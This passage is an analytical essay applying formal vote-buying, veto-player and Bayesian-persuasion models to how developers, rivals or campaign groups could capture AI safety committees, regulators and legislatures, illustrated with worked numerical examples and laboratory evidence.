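Dal Bó defends the assumption of a single outsider by arguing that other interested parties may be unorganised, or may not know that anyone has approached the committee. The assumption fits a developer that asks its own safety committee to approve a model nobody else has heard of, but it fits a public vote on an AI bill much less well. Free capture disappears once a second outsider makes offers, although Dal Bó adds that it can survive if rivals have to pay even a small cost to enter the contest.

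## How much does an organised opponent raise the price?

An opponent who is ready to bid can triple the capture cost without spending anything. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) sets out the standard model of this contest. Two outsiders want opposite decisions from the same body, and each moves once. The first mover, who wants the proposal to pass, makes its offers. The opponent, called the *last mover*, sees those offers and makes its own, and then the members vote.

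All the offers depend on how the member votes, and members care about how they vote, not whether the proposal passes. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, call such members "procedural", unlike the "consequential" members in Dal Bó's model, who care about the result. Pivotal offers don't save the outsider any money when members are procedural.

### Why the first mover buys extra votes

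Suppose a seven-member safety committee decides by majority, and each member dislikes a proposed release but would vote for it if paid 20. With no organised opponent, the developer pays four members 20 each, a total of 80.

Now suppose that a rival company or a campaign group would spend up to 60 to stop the release. If the developer has paid four members 20 each, they are all indifferent, and the opponent can defeat the proposal by offering any one of them a token sum. To hold on to exactly four votes, the developer has to make each of them cost 60 to win back. That means paying each member 80, or 320 in total. (At exactly 60 the opponent would gain nothing by bidding, and we can assume that it stays out.)

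A larger coalition is cheaper. If *k* members have agreed to vote yes, the opponent must win back *k* − 3 of them to get the four no votes it needs. Each then has to cost only 60/(*k* − 3) to win back, so the developer's total is

k × (60/(k − 3) + 20)

| Members bought | Members the opponent must win back | Payment to each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 320 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 | 250 |
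| 6 | 3 | 40 | 240 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 245 |

The developer spends least by buying six votes, two more than it needs. Adding a fifth member halves the premium that each member receives on top of the 20, from 60 to 30. Adding a seventh would cut the premium only from 20 to 15, saving 30 on the first six members, but the seventh would cost 35.

For a body of *N* identical members who each dislike the proposal by *d*, facing an opponent willing to spend *W*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, derive the best number *m* for the opponent to have to win back:

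m = √(W(N − 1) / 2d)

Here the formula gives √(60 × 6 / 40) = 3, so the developer buys a coalition of six. When the formula doesn't give a whole number, the developer has to compare the coalitions on either side. The coalition grows with the opponent's stake and shrinks as members dislike the proposal more. If the members were almost indifferent, the developer would buy all seven for about 105.

The six payments also have to be equal. Suppose the developer spends the same 240 but gives three members 50 and three members 30. The opponent ignores the first three and wins back the others for 10 each, so it defeats the proposal for 30. The developer should move money from the members who are expensive to win back to those who are cheap, until all six would cost the opponent the same. Fehrler and Schneider call this a levelling strategy.

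When members differ in how much they like the proposal, levelling means making them equally costly for the opponent to win back, so the payments are unequal. In the original committee, A and B support the proposal and C to G dislike it by 5, 20, 40, 70 and 100. Without an opponent, the capture cost was 25. With an opponent willing to spend 60, the developer's best plan is to buy five votes and make each cost 30 to win back. If A and B are only just in favour, the payments to A, B, C, D and E are 30, 30, 35, 50 and 70, or 215 in total. A and B would have voted yes without payment, but the developer now has to pay them to stop the opponent from buying their votes. If they had liked the proposal by 30 or more, the developer could have paid them nothing.

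This is another reason not to read much into a lopsided vote. After the sugar industry's contributions, an opponent would have needed to win back 61 of the subsidy's 267 supporters to defeat it. The industry may have wanted a large majority as insurance against an opponent, although we can't tell from Stratmann's estimates whether it did.

### What the opponent's money is worth

In this model, the opponent raises the price from 80 to 240 just by being able and willing to spend 60. The opponent never spends anything to block a coalition that the developer has built properly. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2010) describes this as a strong second-mover advantage, in which the first mover makes offers only if it can deter every counter-offer. If the release were worth less than 240 to the developer, it would offer nothing and the committee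 would vote no. An opponent with no recorded spending may therefore still have decided the outcome.

The first units of the opponent's money matter most. With members who dislike the proposal by 20, the capture cost changes as follows:

| Opponent's willingness to spend | Members bought | Capture cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 80 |
| 12 | 4 | 128 |
| 60 | 6 | 240 |
| 180 | 7 | 455 |

At first, each extra unit the opponent would spend adds 4 units to the developer's bill, because the developer has to protect four members one by one. Once all seven members are in the coalition, each extra unit adds only 1.75. Even a poorly funded opponent is therefore worth having, provided it can see the offers and respond in time.

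Le Breton and colleagues, following Diermeier and Myerson, call the figure of 1.75 the "hurdle factor". If the members are indifferent, the first mover's stake must be more than this many times the opponent's for the first mover to win. Under majority rule the factor is 1.5 for three members and 1.75 for seven, and it approaches 2 as the body grows.

All this assumes the developer knows how much the opponent would spend. Suppose it guesses 45 when the truth is 60. It buys six members at 35 each, and the opponent wins three of them back for 15 each. The proposal fails, and the developer still owes 105 to the three who voted yes. If it had guessed 75, it would have overpaid by 30 but won. An unsure developer should therefore guess high, and an opponent gains from seeming richer or more determined than it is.

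The opponent is also an outsider and may not want what the public wants. If the members had each favoured the release by 20 and the developer had stayed out, the opponent could have bought four no votes for 80. A rival developer that wants to delay a competitor's safe model raises the price of approval in the same way as a group worried about an unsafe model.

### Small committees and longer contests

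Groseclose and Snyder concluded that bare majorities should be rare. Their model treats the legislature as a continuum of members, which is a reasonable approximation for the House of Representatives but a poor one for a committee of seven. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) analysed the model with a finite number of members. Banks derived the conditions under which the first mover buys a bare majority or the whole body, and showed that Groseclose and Snyder's condition for a bare majority was wrong.

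Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the counterexample in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, and repaired their result by adding the assumption that the winner doesn't pay every member of its coalition. A coalition is "flooded" if the winner pays every member, as with the six identical members above. They also argued that another of Banks's results strengthens the claim that bare majorities are rare. Dippel (2012) later showed in *Groseclose and Snyder in finite legislatures* that the main propositions hold for finite bodies, and that Banks's treatment had relied on some restrictions.

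For identical members the effect of size is easy to calculate. Comparing a bare majority with a coalition one member larger shows that the bare majority is cheaper if

W < 4d / (N − 1)

With a dislike of 20, the opponent's stake would have to be below 40 on a panel of three, about 13 on a committee of seven, and 0.8 in a chamber of 101. So "rare" is a fair description of legislatures, but a three-person panel facing a weak opponent could easily split two to one. (Size also interacts with secrecy, which John Morgan and Felix Várdy have studied.)

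Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2009), in *Vote Buying: Legislatures and Lobbying*, let the two outsiders take turns raising their offers for as long as they like. Neither is sure of making the last offer, which removes the advantage of moving second. Le Breton and colleagues summarise the two main results, which depend on whether the outsiders can run out of money.

If budgets are limited, the side with the larger total wins, where a side's total is its budget plus half the value that members together place on voting its way. In the seven-member example, the members' dislike adds up to 140, so the developer needs a budget about 70 larger than its opponent's. If the opponent has 60, the developer needs roughly 130, compared with 240 when the opponent moves last. Every member's opinion affects the result, even if neither side would think of approaching that member.

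If neither side is short of money, the outcome depends on how much each side values winning and on the preferences of a group of members near the median. To win, the side that starts with minority support must value winning more than its rival does, by a margin that depends on that group's preferences. Making an already hostile member more hostile does not raise the price in this case.

The second result seems closer to a contest between two large AI companies, each with far more money than a committee vote would require. A contest between a company and a campaign group doesn't closely match either case, because only the campaign group is likely to run out of money.

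In the two-move model, at most one side pays, but in real politics both sides often do. Buzard and Saiegh (2016), in *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty*, explain this with a three-member model that keeps the same order of moves but assumes neither outsider knows exactly how members will vote. An offer therefore only changes the probability of a yes vote, so no coalition is completely safe and both sides may find it worthwhile to pay.

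In Buzard and Saiegh's model, outsiders often pay nothing to the friendliest member, who is already likely to vote their way, and start with a moderate. If members are equally unpredictable, outsiders still use levelling strategies. If some are harder to predict than others, numerical examples suggest that the largest payments go to members of middling predictability, though Buzard and Saiegh present this as a conjecture. They report support for these patterns in roll-call data from the House of Representatives.

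### Do buyers behave this way?

Fehrler and Schneider ran the first laboratory test of the model, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2021. Students in Zurich played the two outsiders. A computer played the members and cast each member's vote for the side that gave that member the higher payoff. The experiment therefore tests only the buyers' behaviour and doesn't show whether real members would sell, or how they would react to being asked.

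In the main games, 162 students faced committees of seven. (The 2019 paper's text gives 162 as the total number of students, but its table of sessions lists another 112 who faced committees of three.) After three practice rounds, each student played each of seven scenarios once, with a new partner and a randomly assigned role each time. Winning was always worth 300 to the first mover. Students kept part of what they won and earned 52 Swiss francs on average.

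The table shows how many members the first mover should have paid and how many it paid on average. The last two columns show how often it won when the two sides moved in turn and when they moved at the same time.

| Members' dislike of the proposal | Opponent's prize | Members to pay, in theory | Members paid, on average | Won, moving first | Won, moving at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
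| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 5.6 | 80% | 93% |
| 19.5 | 12 | 4 | 4.9 | 73% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 7 | 6.3 | 66% | 90% |
| 19.5 | 60 | 6 | 3.8 | 49% | 78% |
| 19.5 | 180 | 0 | 0.7 | 0% | 48% |
| Three in favour by 12.5, four against by 19.5 | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 76% | 85% |
| Three in favour by 12.5, four against by 19.5 | 60 | 6 | 5.1 | 49% | 78% |

In theory, the first mover should win every scenario except the fifth, where it should never win because the opponent's prize is so large. The fourth scenario is almost the same as the worked example, and the right answer is to buy six members for 238. Students offered only 141 on average, and about a third offered nothing. But those who won got 6.2 votes on average, so they had found roughly the right coalition. Students who gave up also missed little, since a perfect plan would have earned a profit of only 62.

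Students' choices often differed from the theory's exact predictions, but they mostly responded to incentives in the predicted direction. They paid more members when the members' dislike was weaker. They also paid more members when the opponent's prize was larger, except between the second and fourth scenarios, because so many students gave up in the fourth. Across the first five scenarios, the theory explains 42% of the variation in how many members the first mover paid and 21% of the variation in total offers.

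In the first four scenarios, between 85% and 100% of the plans that paid more than one member levelled the payments, leaving those members equally costly to win back. In the two scenarios where members differed, only about a third of plans did so. Many students were probably just paying everyone the same amount, which is correct when members are identical.

Opponents usually offered nothing when they moved last, as the theory predicted. But in 36% of the cases where the opponent won when the theory predicted it would lose, it did so by spending more than the prize was worth. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. A developer facing a committed campaign group might underestimate its resistance, as these first movers did, if it considered only the group's financial interest.

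When both sides moved at once, the theory was much less accurate. In the first five scenarios it explained 10% of the variation in the number of members paid and 3% in total offers, and it had no predictive power in the last two. Opponents spent more, levelling became less common, and the side proposing the change won more often in every scenario. Its success rate rose most in the fifth, from zero to nearly half. Losing the last move hurt the opponent there, even though its prize was still 180.

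When both sides make their offers at once, the problem resembles a Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Either side could exploit a fixed plan if it guessed it, so both have to randomise. Fehrler and Schneider could compute the equilibria only for committees of three. If the members are almost indifferent and the opponent's prize is 2, a developer that moves first should spend 5 to be certain of winning. If both move at once, it should offer an average of 2.25 and accept up to a 4% chance of losing. In the laboratory, developers offered about 6.5 in both cases, so the predicted saving did not appear.

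### Does the opponent get the last word?

In *Special Interest Politics* (2001), Grossman and Helpman call the fixed order of moves artificial. They ask why one interest group should be able to make its offers first, and what stops the second from approaching members at the same time. In the experiment, developers won more often without the fixed order, so a price of 240 is probably too high for a contest in which neither side can wait to see the other's offers.

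Fehrler and Schneider report a reasonable reply from Groseclose and Snyder. A proposal has to beat the status quo, so its sponsor must first put together a majority, which defenders of the status quo can then attack. If the sponsor has to keep its coalition together over several sessions, opponents can attack it more than once.

The side that opposes a change benefits from being able to move last. When a developer needs a licence and the regulator publishes the application before voting, critics can respond to the developer's campaign. When a legislature considers a new AI safety law, the law's supporters have to build the majority, and the developers who oppose it can move last. AI companies that fund opposite sides of the same fight may be in either position. If no opponent knows about the vote, nobody can respond, and the price in the worked example falls back to 80.

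## Is it cheaper to block a decision than to obtain one?

When several bodies must all agree to a decision, an outsider that wants it has to win over every one of them, so the cost is the sum of their prices. Blocking the decision takes only one refusal, so the cost is the price of whichever body is cheapest to sway.

Suppose an AI safety rule takes effect only if an executive and two seven-member bodies, each deciding by majority, all agree to it. Any member will switch sides for 10 and the executive will for 25, and no one else is bidding. If both bodies favour the rule by five votes to two and the executive would sign it, an outsider can block it by switching two votes in either body, for 20. If instead a developer wants a proposal that both bodies oppose by five to two and the executive also opposes, it has to buy two votes in each body and the executive's signature, for 20 + 20 + 25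 = 65.

| Who must agree | Obtaining a decision they oppose | Blocking a decision they favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body, by majority | 20 | 20 |
| Two bodies, by majority | 40 | 20 |
| Two bodies, by majority, and the executive | 65 | 20 |
| Two bodies, by five votes of seven, and the executive | 85 | 10 |

With a single body and majority rule, obtaining a decision and blocking one cost the same. Adding a veto point raises the cost of obtaining a decision, but it never raises the cost of blocking one and may lower it. If an adviser who would refuse for 5 also had to sign, blocking would cost 5. A five-vote threshold has a similar effect, because one member switching sides is then enough to defeat a proposal supported five to two. A higher threshold therefore protects only against decisions that need those votes to pass.

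These prices apply if members care about how they vote. If they care only about the outcome, Dal Bó's pivotal offers bring the price of getting each body to approve or block a decision close to zero. These offers don't work on the executive, who decides alone, so obtaining the decision would cost about 25, while blocking it would cost almost nothing.

### When the other side can respond

Blocking a decision is still cheaper than obtaining one when an opponent can make counter-offers. If the members of a seven-member body are indifferent to the outcome, the side that makes the first offers (the first mover) must spend 1.75 times its opponent's budget to win a majority. This ratio is called the hurdle factor. Le Breton and Zaporozhets show that if there are several bodies and each has a veto, their hurdle factors add up, because the opponent can spend its whole budget on any one body and the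 first mover has to protect every body against that.

In the example, the factor for obtaining a decision is 1.75 + 1.75 + 1 = 4.5. An outsider that moves first to block the decision needs a factor of only 1, because it can pay the executive as much as the other side could offer and ignore everyone else. Against an opponent willing to spend 60, obtaining the decision costs 270 and blocking it costs 60.

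Le Breton and colleagues calculate the factors for the UN Security Council and for a 1971 proposal to amend Canada's constitution. Le Breton and Zaporozhets calculate them for US federal legislation.

| Decision rule | Factor for obtaining | Factor for blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Security Council | 6.43 | 1 |
| Canadian proposal | 5 | 1 |
| US federal legislation | 4.31 | 1.75 |

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members has a veto, so a first mover that wants to pass a resolution has to pay each of them as much as the opponent's full budget. Paying the ten other members adds only 10/7 of that budget in total. A first mover that wants to block a resolution only has to pay the permanent members a total equal to the opponent's budget.

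The US figures differ because Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of both chambers. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, put the factor at 5 (1 for the president and 2 for each chamber). They reasoned that lobbyists would ignore the override, since buying two-thirds of both chambers has a factor of 6. Le Breton and Zaporozhets include the override in their calculation and get 4.31. An opponent that pays the president to veto a bill must also hold a third of one chamber to prevent an override, so the veto is worth less to it, and the president receives about 8% of the first mover's money instead of 20%. Their answer looks better, and it suggests that overrides are useful because without one, an outsider could block any bill by paying the president alone, for a factor of 1.

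Weakening individual vetoes has a similar effect. Le Breton and colleagues consider a Security Council in which a resolution needs nine votes and the approval of any three permanent members. Under this rule, the factor for blocking a resolution rises from 1 to 1.67. By the same method, the factor for obtaining one falls from 6.43 to about 3.10.

### What happens if nobody decides?

Whether a developer has to obtain a decision or block one depends on the default outcome. In the earlier example of two bodies and an executive, the developer has to obtain a decision if an AI system may not run until they approve it, and has to block one if the system may run unless they act to stop it. The people, their opinions and their prices are the same in both cases.

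| What the outsider wants | System needs approval | System runs unless stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer wants to run a system that both bodies (5–2) and the executive consider unsafe | 65 | 20 |
| A rival wants to stop a system that both bodies (5–2) and the executive consider safe | 20 | 65 |

If the bodies need five votes, the developer's costs are 85 and 10. An approval requirement makes it expensive to get an unsafe system running, but also cheap to keep a safe one from running. Designers have to decide which mistake is worse. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, points out more generally that obstacles to legislation favour the status quo, whatever it is, rather than limited government as such.

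The cost of 20 for keeping an unsafe system running may be an overestimate. If inaction is enough, the outsider doesn't need anyone to vote its way. It only needs the question never to come up, or to come up too late. For the same reason, a regime's label can mislead. Suppose a law requires a licence but treats it as granted if the regulator hasn't answered within 90 days. After day 90, the system runs unless someone has stopped it.

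A decision can also change the default. A developer that pays 65 for a permanent licence can then defend it against revocation for 20. If the licence expires after a year, the developer has to obtain approval again. Blocking has a recurring cost too, since supporters of a safety rule can propose it again. An outsider that pays 20 to block the rule each time has spent 80 after four proposals.

Stephenson builds a model around this durability. One party wants a new law and can soften it with concessions to the party it would burden, partly because a softer law is less likely to be repealed when the other party takes power. Extra veto points make the law harder to pass, but they also make it harder to repeal, so a party that briefly controls all of them has less reason to compromise. Stephenson finds that dividing power can therefore make new laws more or less frequent, and more or less extreme.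 An outsider that wants a lasting exemption for AI developers might do best to wait until sympathetic people hold every veto point.

### Pivots and veto players

Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), asks which policies a legislature can change. Suppose the seven members of a body prefer safety rules of strictness 1 to 7, one member at each level, and any change needs five votes. To make the rule stricter, its supporters need members 3 to 7, so member 3 decides. To relax it, they need members 1 to 5, so member 5 decides. A rule between 3 and 5 therefore cannot be changed, because member 3 rejects anything stricter and member 5 rejects anything more lenient.

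Krehbiel calls the deciding members *pivots* and the range between them the *gridlock interval*. In the US Congress, the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds needed to override a veto determine the pivots. If an executive who prefers a strictness of 6.5 also had a final veto in the seven-member example, the interval would extend from 3 to 6.5.

If the current rule is inside the interval, an outsider that likes it doesn't have to pay anyone unless somebody else starts paying to change it. An outsider that wants to move the rule has to pay the pivot, and perhaps others. But the hurdles don't protect a default far outside the interval. If there is no safety rule (a strictness of 0), every member would vote for a modest one, so an outsider that wants to prevent it has to pay.

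George Tsebelis generalised this reasoning to *veto players*, the individuals or institutions whose agreement a change requires. Generally, the more of them there are and the further apart their views, the fewer changes are possible. Testa reports in *Bicameralism* that many studies associate more veto players with policies that change less, in areas such as taxation and labour law. These studies count anyone who can block legislation, so they are only indirect evidence about second chambers.

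This theory doesn't always predict the price of influence. Testa notes that if policies lie on a single line and a second chamber represents the same voters as the first, the second chamber doesn't affect which laws can pass. It still matters to an outsider buying votes, because paying members of one chamber doesn't change any votes in the other. In the example above, adding a second body with identical opinions doubles the cost of obtaining a decision, from 20 to 40.

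The number of refusals doesn't show how much a veto matters. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews a basic model in which everyone knows what everyone else wants. Nobody uses the veto, because the proposer offers only what will pass, but the possibility of a veto still changes the offer. An executive who has never refused a licence may have greatly influenced what developers applied for, and so may an outsider with leverage over that executive.

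### Why bodies create hurdles of their own

Myerson and Diermeier model a legislative chamber whose members choose its internal rules to maximise the payments they receive from outsiders. Rules that make a decision harder to buy increase the payment if an outsider buys it, but also the risk that the outsider gives up and pays nothing. They find that a presidential veto or a second chamber can encourage a chamber to create internal veto players or supermajority rules, while a chamber that decides alone may delegate its power to a leader.

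This example uses made-up odds. Suppose the opponent would spend 100, and the chance that the first mover can afford *r* times that amount is 1/r². The table gives the average payment to a seven-member body under four internal rules, both when it decides alone and when a second seven-member body and an executive must also agree. The second body and the executive together add 2.75 to the hurdle factor.

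| How the body decides | Its hurdle factor | Average payment if it decides alone | Average payment if the others must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leader decides | 1 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Four votes of seven | 1.75 | 57 | 8.6 |
| Five votes of seven | 2.33 | 43 | 9.0 |
| Unanimity | 7 | 14 | 7.4 |

A body that decides alone does best with a single leader, because a low price attracts more buyers. When other bodies must also agree, the total price is already high, so a body that raises its own price increases the total by a smaller proportion. It can then charge more without losing many buyers, so it prefers a five-vote threshold.

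Members of an expert panel presumably don't choose their rules to maximise bribes, but the same incentive applies to anything an outsider can offer, including concessions, attention and jobs. If it has any effect, an oversight system with many bodies will tend to add more hurdles within each one, making decisions harder to obtain and, as the five-vote example showed, easier to block.

### When more veto points make capture easier

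The sum assumes that each veto point is a separate purchase whose price doesn't depend on the others. Testa describes two ways this can fail. In Testa's model, legislators care about policy as well as money. A second chamber still raises the cost of lobbying if the two chambers have similar views, but if they are polarised, electoral incentives make capture easier. Testa also cites cross-country evidence on corruption, in which polarisation between chambers reduces the benefit of having two.

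A second chamber can also make legislators cheaper to buy when time is short. Facchini and Testa (2016), in *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, model a lobby that bargains with legislators who have a limited number of sessions to pass a policy. The legislators would most like to pass a cheap version that serves the public, but they prefer the lobby's expensive version to passing nothing. With one chamber, a legislator who turns down the lobby can still pass the cheap version later. With two, an early refusal may leave too little time for both chambers to act, so legislators have more to lose by refusing and the lobby can pay less. Facchini and Testa conclude that a second chamber can still help when time isn't short.

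Nebraska abolished its second chamber in the 1930s amid fears of a "lobbyist's paradise" and now appears to be among the least corrupt US states. One state can't settle the question, since Nebraska may differ from other states in many ways.

The deadline argument would apply if several reviewers had to agree on safety conditions before a model's launch date and preferred weak conditions to none. If the model can't launch without their approval, delay hurts the developer instead, and the bargaining advantage shifts to the reviewers.

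Veto points can also weaken each other's scrutiny. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* suggests that each institution may wrongly rely on the others to review a decision carefully. Testa describes a model by Iaryczower and colleagues in which members of a second chamber treat a large majority in the first as a sign that a bill is good. This is sensible if the first chamber voted honestly. But if an outsider bought that majority as insurance against an opponent, the same payments also help persuade the second chamber, so swaying both chambers costs less than the sum of swaying each separately.

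### The chair and the appointing authority

Somebody decides what the members vote on, and somebody decided who the members are. Either can be a veto point without casting a vote.

Cameron and McCarty describe the standard model of an agenda-setter, which comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978). The agenda-setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and if it fails, the status quo remains. Suppose a committee can adopt a safety rule of any strictness from 0 to 10, there is currently no rule (a 0), and the deciding member would like a 4. This member accepts any proposal closer to 4 than 0 is, which means anything up to 8. A strict chair who sets the agenda can get an 8, and a lenient one can get a 1, without changing any member's mind. If the default were 3 instead of 0, the member would accept only proposals between 3 and 5. A reasonable default therefore limits what an outsider could gain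 through the chair, and so does letting members amend the proposal.

An outsider that wants to block a decision can sometimes influence the chair instead of the members. If the chair alone decides what reaches a vote and would shelve the safety rule for 15, blocking costs 15 instead of 20. But if any four members can force a vote, the chair's help is worth nothing, because the outsider still has to switch two of the five supporters.

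An outsider that wants to obtain a decision can rely on the chair alone only if enough members already prefer the proposal to the default. If members oppose the proposal five to two, a friendly chair can put it to a vote, but it will lose. If the chair is hostile, the outsider must also pay to overcome the chair's opposition.

Facchini and Testa cite studies in which legislators with the power to make proposals received larger campaign contributions, so donors seem to value this power. How much donors gain from lobbying other members depends on whether the agenda-setter can change allies. *Lobbying and Legislative Organization* models lobbying as supplying information and finds that votes of confidence, as in European parliaments, make agenda-setters less willing to change allies, which gives interest groups less reason to lobby the legislature.

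The appointing authority matters most when a body will make many similar decisions. If a committee would oppose each of ten releases by five to two, buying two votes every time costs 200 in total. Replacing two opponents with supporters would win all ten decisions without further payment, so influencing the appointments is cheaper if it costs less than 200. The threshold is actually somewhat lower, because appointees may change their minds once they have secure terms. For a single decision by sitting members, the appointing authority is useful only if it can also dismiss them.

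Whoever appoints a body's members can sometimes block its decisions by leaving seats empty. Suppose five members support a proposal, two oppose it, and approval needs four votes however many seats are filled. If two supporters leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining three can't approve it. If approval needed only a majority of the members present, the three supporters would still outvote the two opponents.

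## Can members be swayed without paying them?

Evidence, help and threats can all win votes without a payment, so a record of payments would miss them.

### Choosing the test

A developer that chooses the safety test can make approval more likely without misreporting any results. Suppose three members all think the chance that a system is safe is 0.3. They would all approve a system they knew was safe and refuse one they knew was unsafe, but they differ in how sure they need to be. One approves if the chance is at least 0.4, another needs 0.5 and the third needs 0.75, so without more evidence all three refuse.

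If 30 of 100 such systems are safe, a perfect test would pass those 30 and fail the rest, so the committee would approve 30. The developer does better with a test that passes every safe system and some unsafe ones. If 30 unsafe systems pass, half the systems that pass are safe, which is just enough for the member who needs 0.5. Under majority rule, the committee then approves 60.

| Who decides | Belief the test must produce | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance of approval |
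| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The easiest member alone | 0.4 | 30 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Majority | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.75 | 30 | 10 | 0.4 |

The chance of approval is the starting belief that the system is safe divided by the belief a pass must produce, for example 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) derives this formula for a single decision-maker, using a method Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The members know how the test works and how many unsafe systems it lets through, and draw the right conclusion from a pass. The developer benefits because members can't tell from the test which of the passing systems are unsafe.

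Stricter voting rules force the developer to provide a better test. To see who gains, suppose each member loses 1 if the body approves an unsafe system. The members' required beliefs then imply that they value a safe system at 1.5, 1 and 1/3. The table shows each member's average gain per decision, compared with refusing everything.

| Who decides | Member who needs 0.4 | Member who needs 0.5 | Member who needs 0.75 |
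| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The easiest member alone | 0 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Majority | 0.15 | 0 | −0.20 |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |

Even the member who is easiest to convince does best under unanimity. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves more generally that if members rank the possible states of the world in the same order, and would all vote the same way if they knew the truth, none of them loses from a higher vote threshold. Unanimity is therefore a good defence against a developer's choice of test. But a higher threshold also makes it cheaper to block a decision, as the example of the two bodies and the executive showed, so unanimity is a bad defence against a rival who wants to keep a safe system off the market.

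Alonso and Câmara doubt that members who kept majority rule could stick to a promise to refuse any system that hasn't passed a perfect test. A voting rule is easier to stick to than such a promise. If a system passed a very good but imperfect test, a majority would want to approve it, and nothing would stop them from breaking the promise.

### Different evidence for different majorities

The developer has more scope to sway members without paying them when they want different things. We can apply Alonso and Câmara's example of three voters to a system meant for hospitals, schools and courts, with one committee member representing each sector. The system will benefit one sector and harm the other two, and each sector is equally likely to benefit. A member gains 1.1 if their own sector benefits and loses 1 if it doesn't.

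Without evidence, each member expects to lose 0.3, so all three refuse. If a test showed both sectors that the system would harm, the members for those sectors would refuse and the proposal would still fail. But suppose the test shows only one of them. If it shows that the courts would be harmed, the members for hospitals and schools each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. Their average gain is 0.05, so they approve. The other two members form a majority whichever sector the test identifies, so the system is certain to be approved, and every member is worse off by 0.3 on average than without the test.

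Alonso and Câmara show that under simple majority rule, evidence chosen this way always leaves a majority of members no better off than if they had voted without it. That majority is worse off if the outsider needs different results to convince different majorities. This can happen even among members who would agree if they knew everything, for instance because some worry more about one possible flaw and some about another. It can't happen under unanimity, where the evidence has to convince everyone at once.

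An outsider may not need a test to sway members. Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, finds that interest groups can design different messages for different winning coalitions. Alonso and Câmara also consider an outsider who privately shows the facts to an endorser, who then makes a recommendation. If the outsider can choose any endorser, this can work as well as the best test. The ideal endorser likes the proposal more than the members do but less than the outsider does, and recommends which members should approve it. On this theory, letting a developer pick its own outside reviewer could be as risky as letting it design the test.

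### When one member convinces another

Reading a technical report takes time, so many members will rely on a colleague who has read it. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies an outsider who decides which members see the evidence and in what order. The result is a "persuasion cascade", in which one member investigates and approves, and this convinces another to approve without investigating.

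In the paper's main model, two members must both agree. Suppose each gains 10 if a project turns out to be good for them and loses 10 if it turns out to be bad. Studying the report takes time and effort worth 2, and shows a member which it will be. A member who puts the chance of a good outcome below 0.2 refuses without reading the report. Above 0.5, the member will approve without reading it, but between 0.5 and 0.8 would prefer to read it first. Above 0.8, the member doesn't want to read it even if the outsider offers it.

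If a firm opponent with a starting belief of 0.18 decides alone, the project has no chance. In a second case, another member also has a veto, and any project that is good for the firm opponent is also good for this member.

| New member's starting belief | What happens | Chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | The new member reads the report. Approval raises the opponent's belief to 0.6, so the opponent follows. | 0.3 |
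| 0.6 | An approval would raise the opponent's belief only to 0.3, so the opponent still refuses. | 0 |
| 0.9 | The new member is too keen to read the report, so approval tells the opponent nothing. | 0 |

The opponent's new belief is 0.18 divided by the other member's starting belief, because approval is more informative when it comes from someone who was harder to please. The most enthusiastic ally is therefore not the most useful, and an extra veto holder can help the outsider. In the vote-buying models, by contrast, adding a veto holder never makes a decision cheaper if each has its own price.

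Cascades work only if one member's good news is also good news for the other. Caillaud and Tirole find that the outsider is better off when members' interests are closely aligned, because if they conflict, one member's approval is a reason for the other to refuse. Conflict helped the developer in the example of the hospitals, schools and courts because the vote was by majority rule. The developer could leave out whoever lost, so disagreement gave it more majorities to choose from. If the decision had to be unanimous, it would need to win over everyone, and disagreement would make that harder. A committee with varied interests is therefore better protected if it also requires broad agreement.

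An outsider may also gain by leaving each member unsure whether the others have already been won over. Caillaud and Tirole show that in their simpler schemes, which don't rely on this uncertainty, the outsider can get the same result even if members talk to each other. They describe this finding as fragile, partly because it assumes that a member who studies the report learns everything he or she needs to know. If the report is uncertain, a member might want a colleague to check it too.

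Schnakenberg finds that when access to members is costly, interest groups prefer to give information to allies, who use it to persuade less sympathetic colleagues. Awad's *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (2020) also treats allies as go-betweens. In the seven-member committee from the earlier examples, the developer might give its evidence to A and let A talk to C and D. But the model of cascades suggests that C and D won't learn much from A's support if they expect A to support every release.

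### Members who can check for themselves

So far, members have received evidence only from the outsider. Akkar also lets each member investigate privately, at a cost, after seeing the developer's test. This makes the developer's test better, even if no member investigates.

Suppose the member who needs a belief of 0.75 would investigate further unless the developer's test had already raised the belief to 0.9. To avoid an investigation that might go badly, the developer provides a test that raises the belief to 0.9. Only about 3 of the 70 unsafe systems can then pass, instead of 10, and the chance of approval falls from 0.4 to 0.33.

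Akkar concludes that it is best to let the most demanding member decide alone. No other voting rule approves more good proposals, approves fewer bad ones or requires less effort from members. The most demanding member is the one with the highest standard after allowing for ability to investigate, who may not be the one most opposed at the start. Earlier work on committees without an outside lobbyist reached less clear-cut answers. Akkar cites a 2004 paper by Persico, which found that requiring large majorities often discourages members from investigating.

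I would be wary of building an oversight body on this result.

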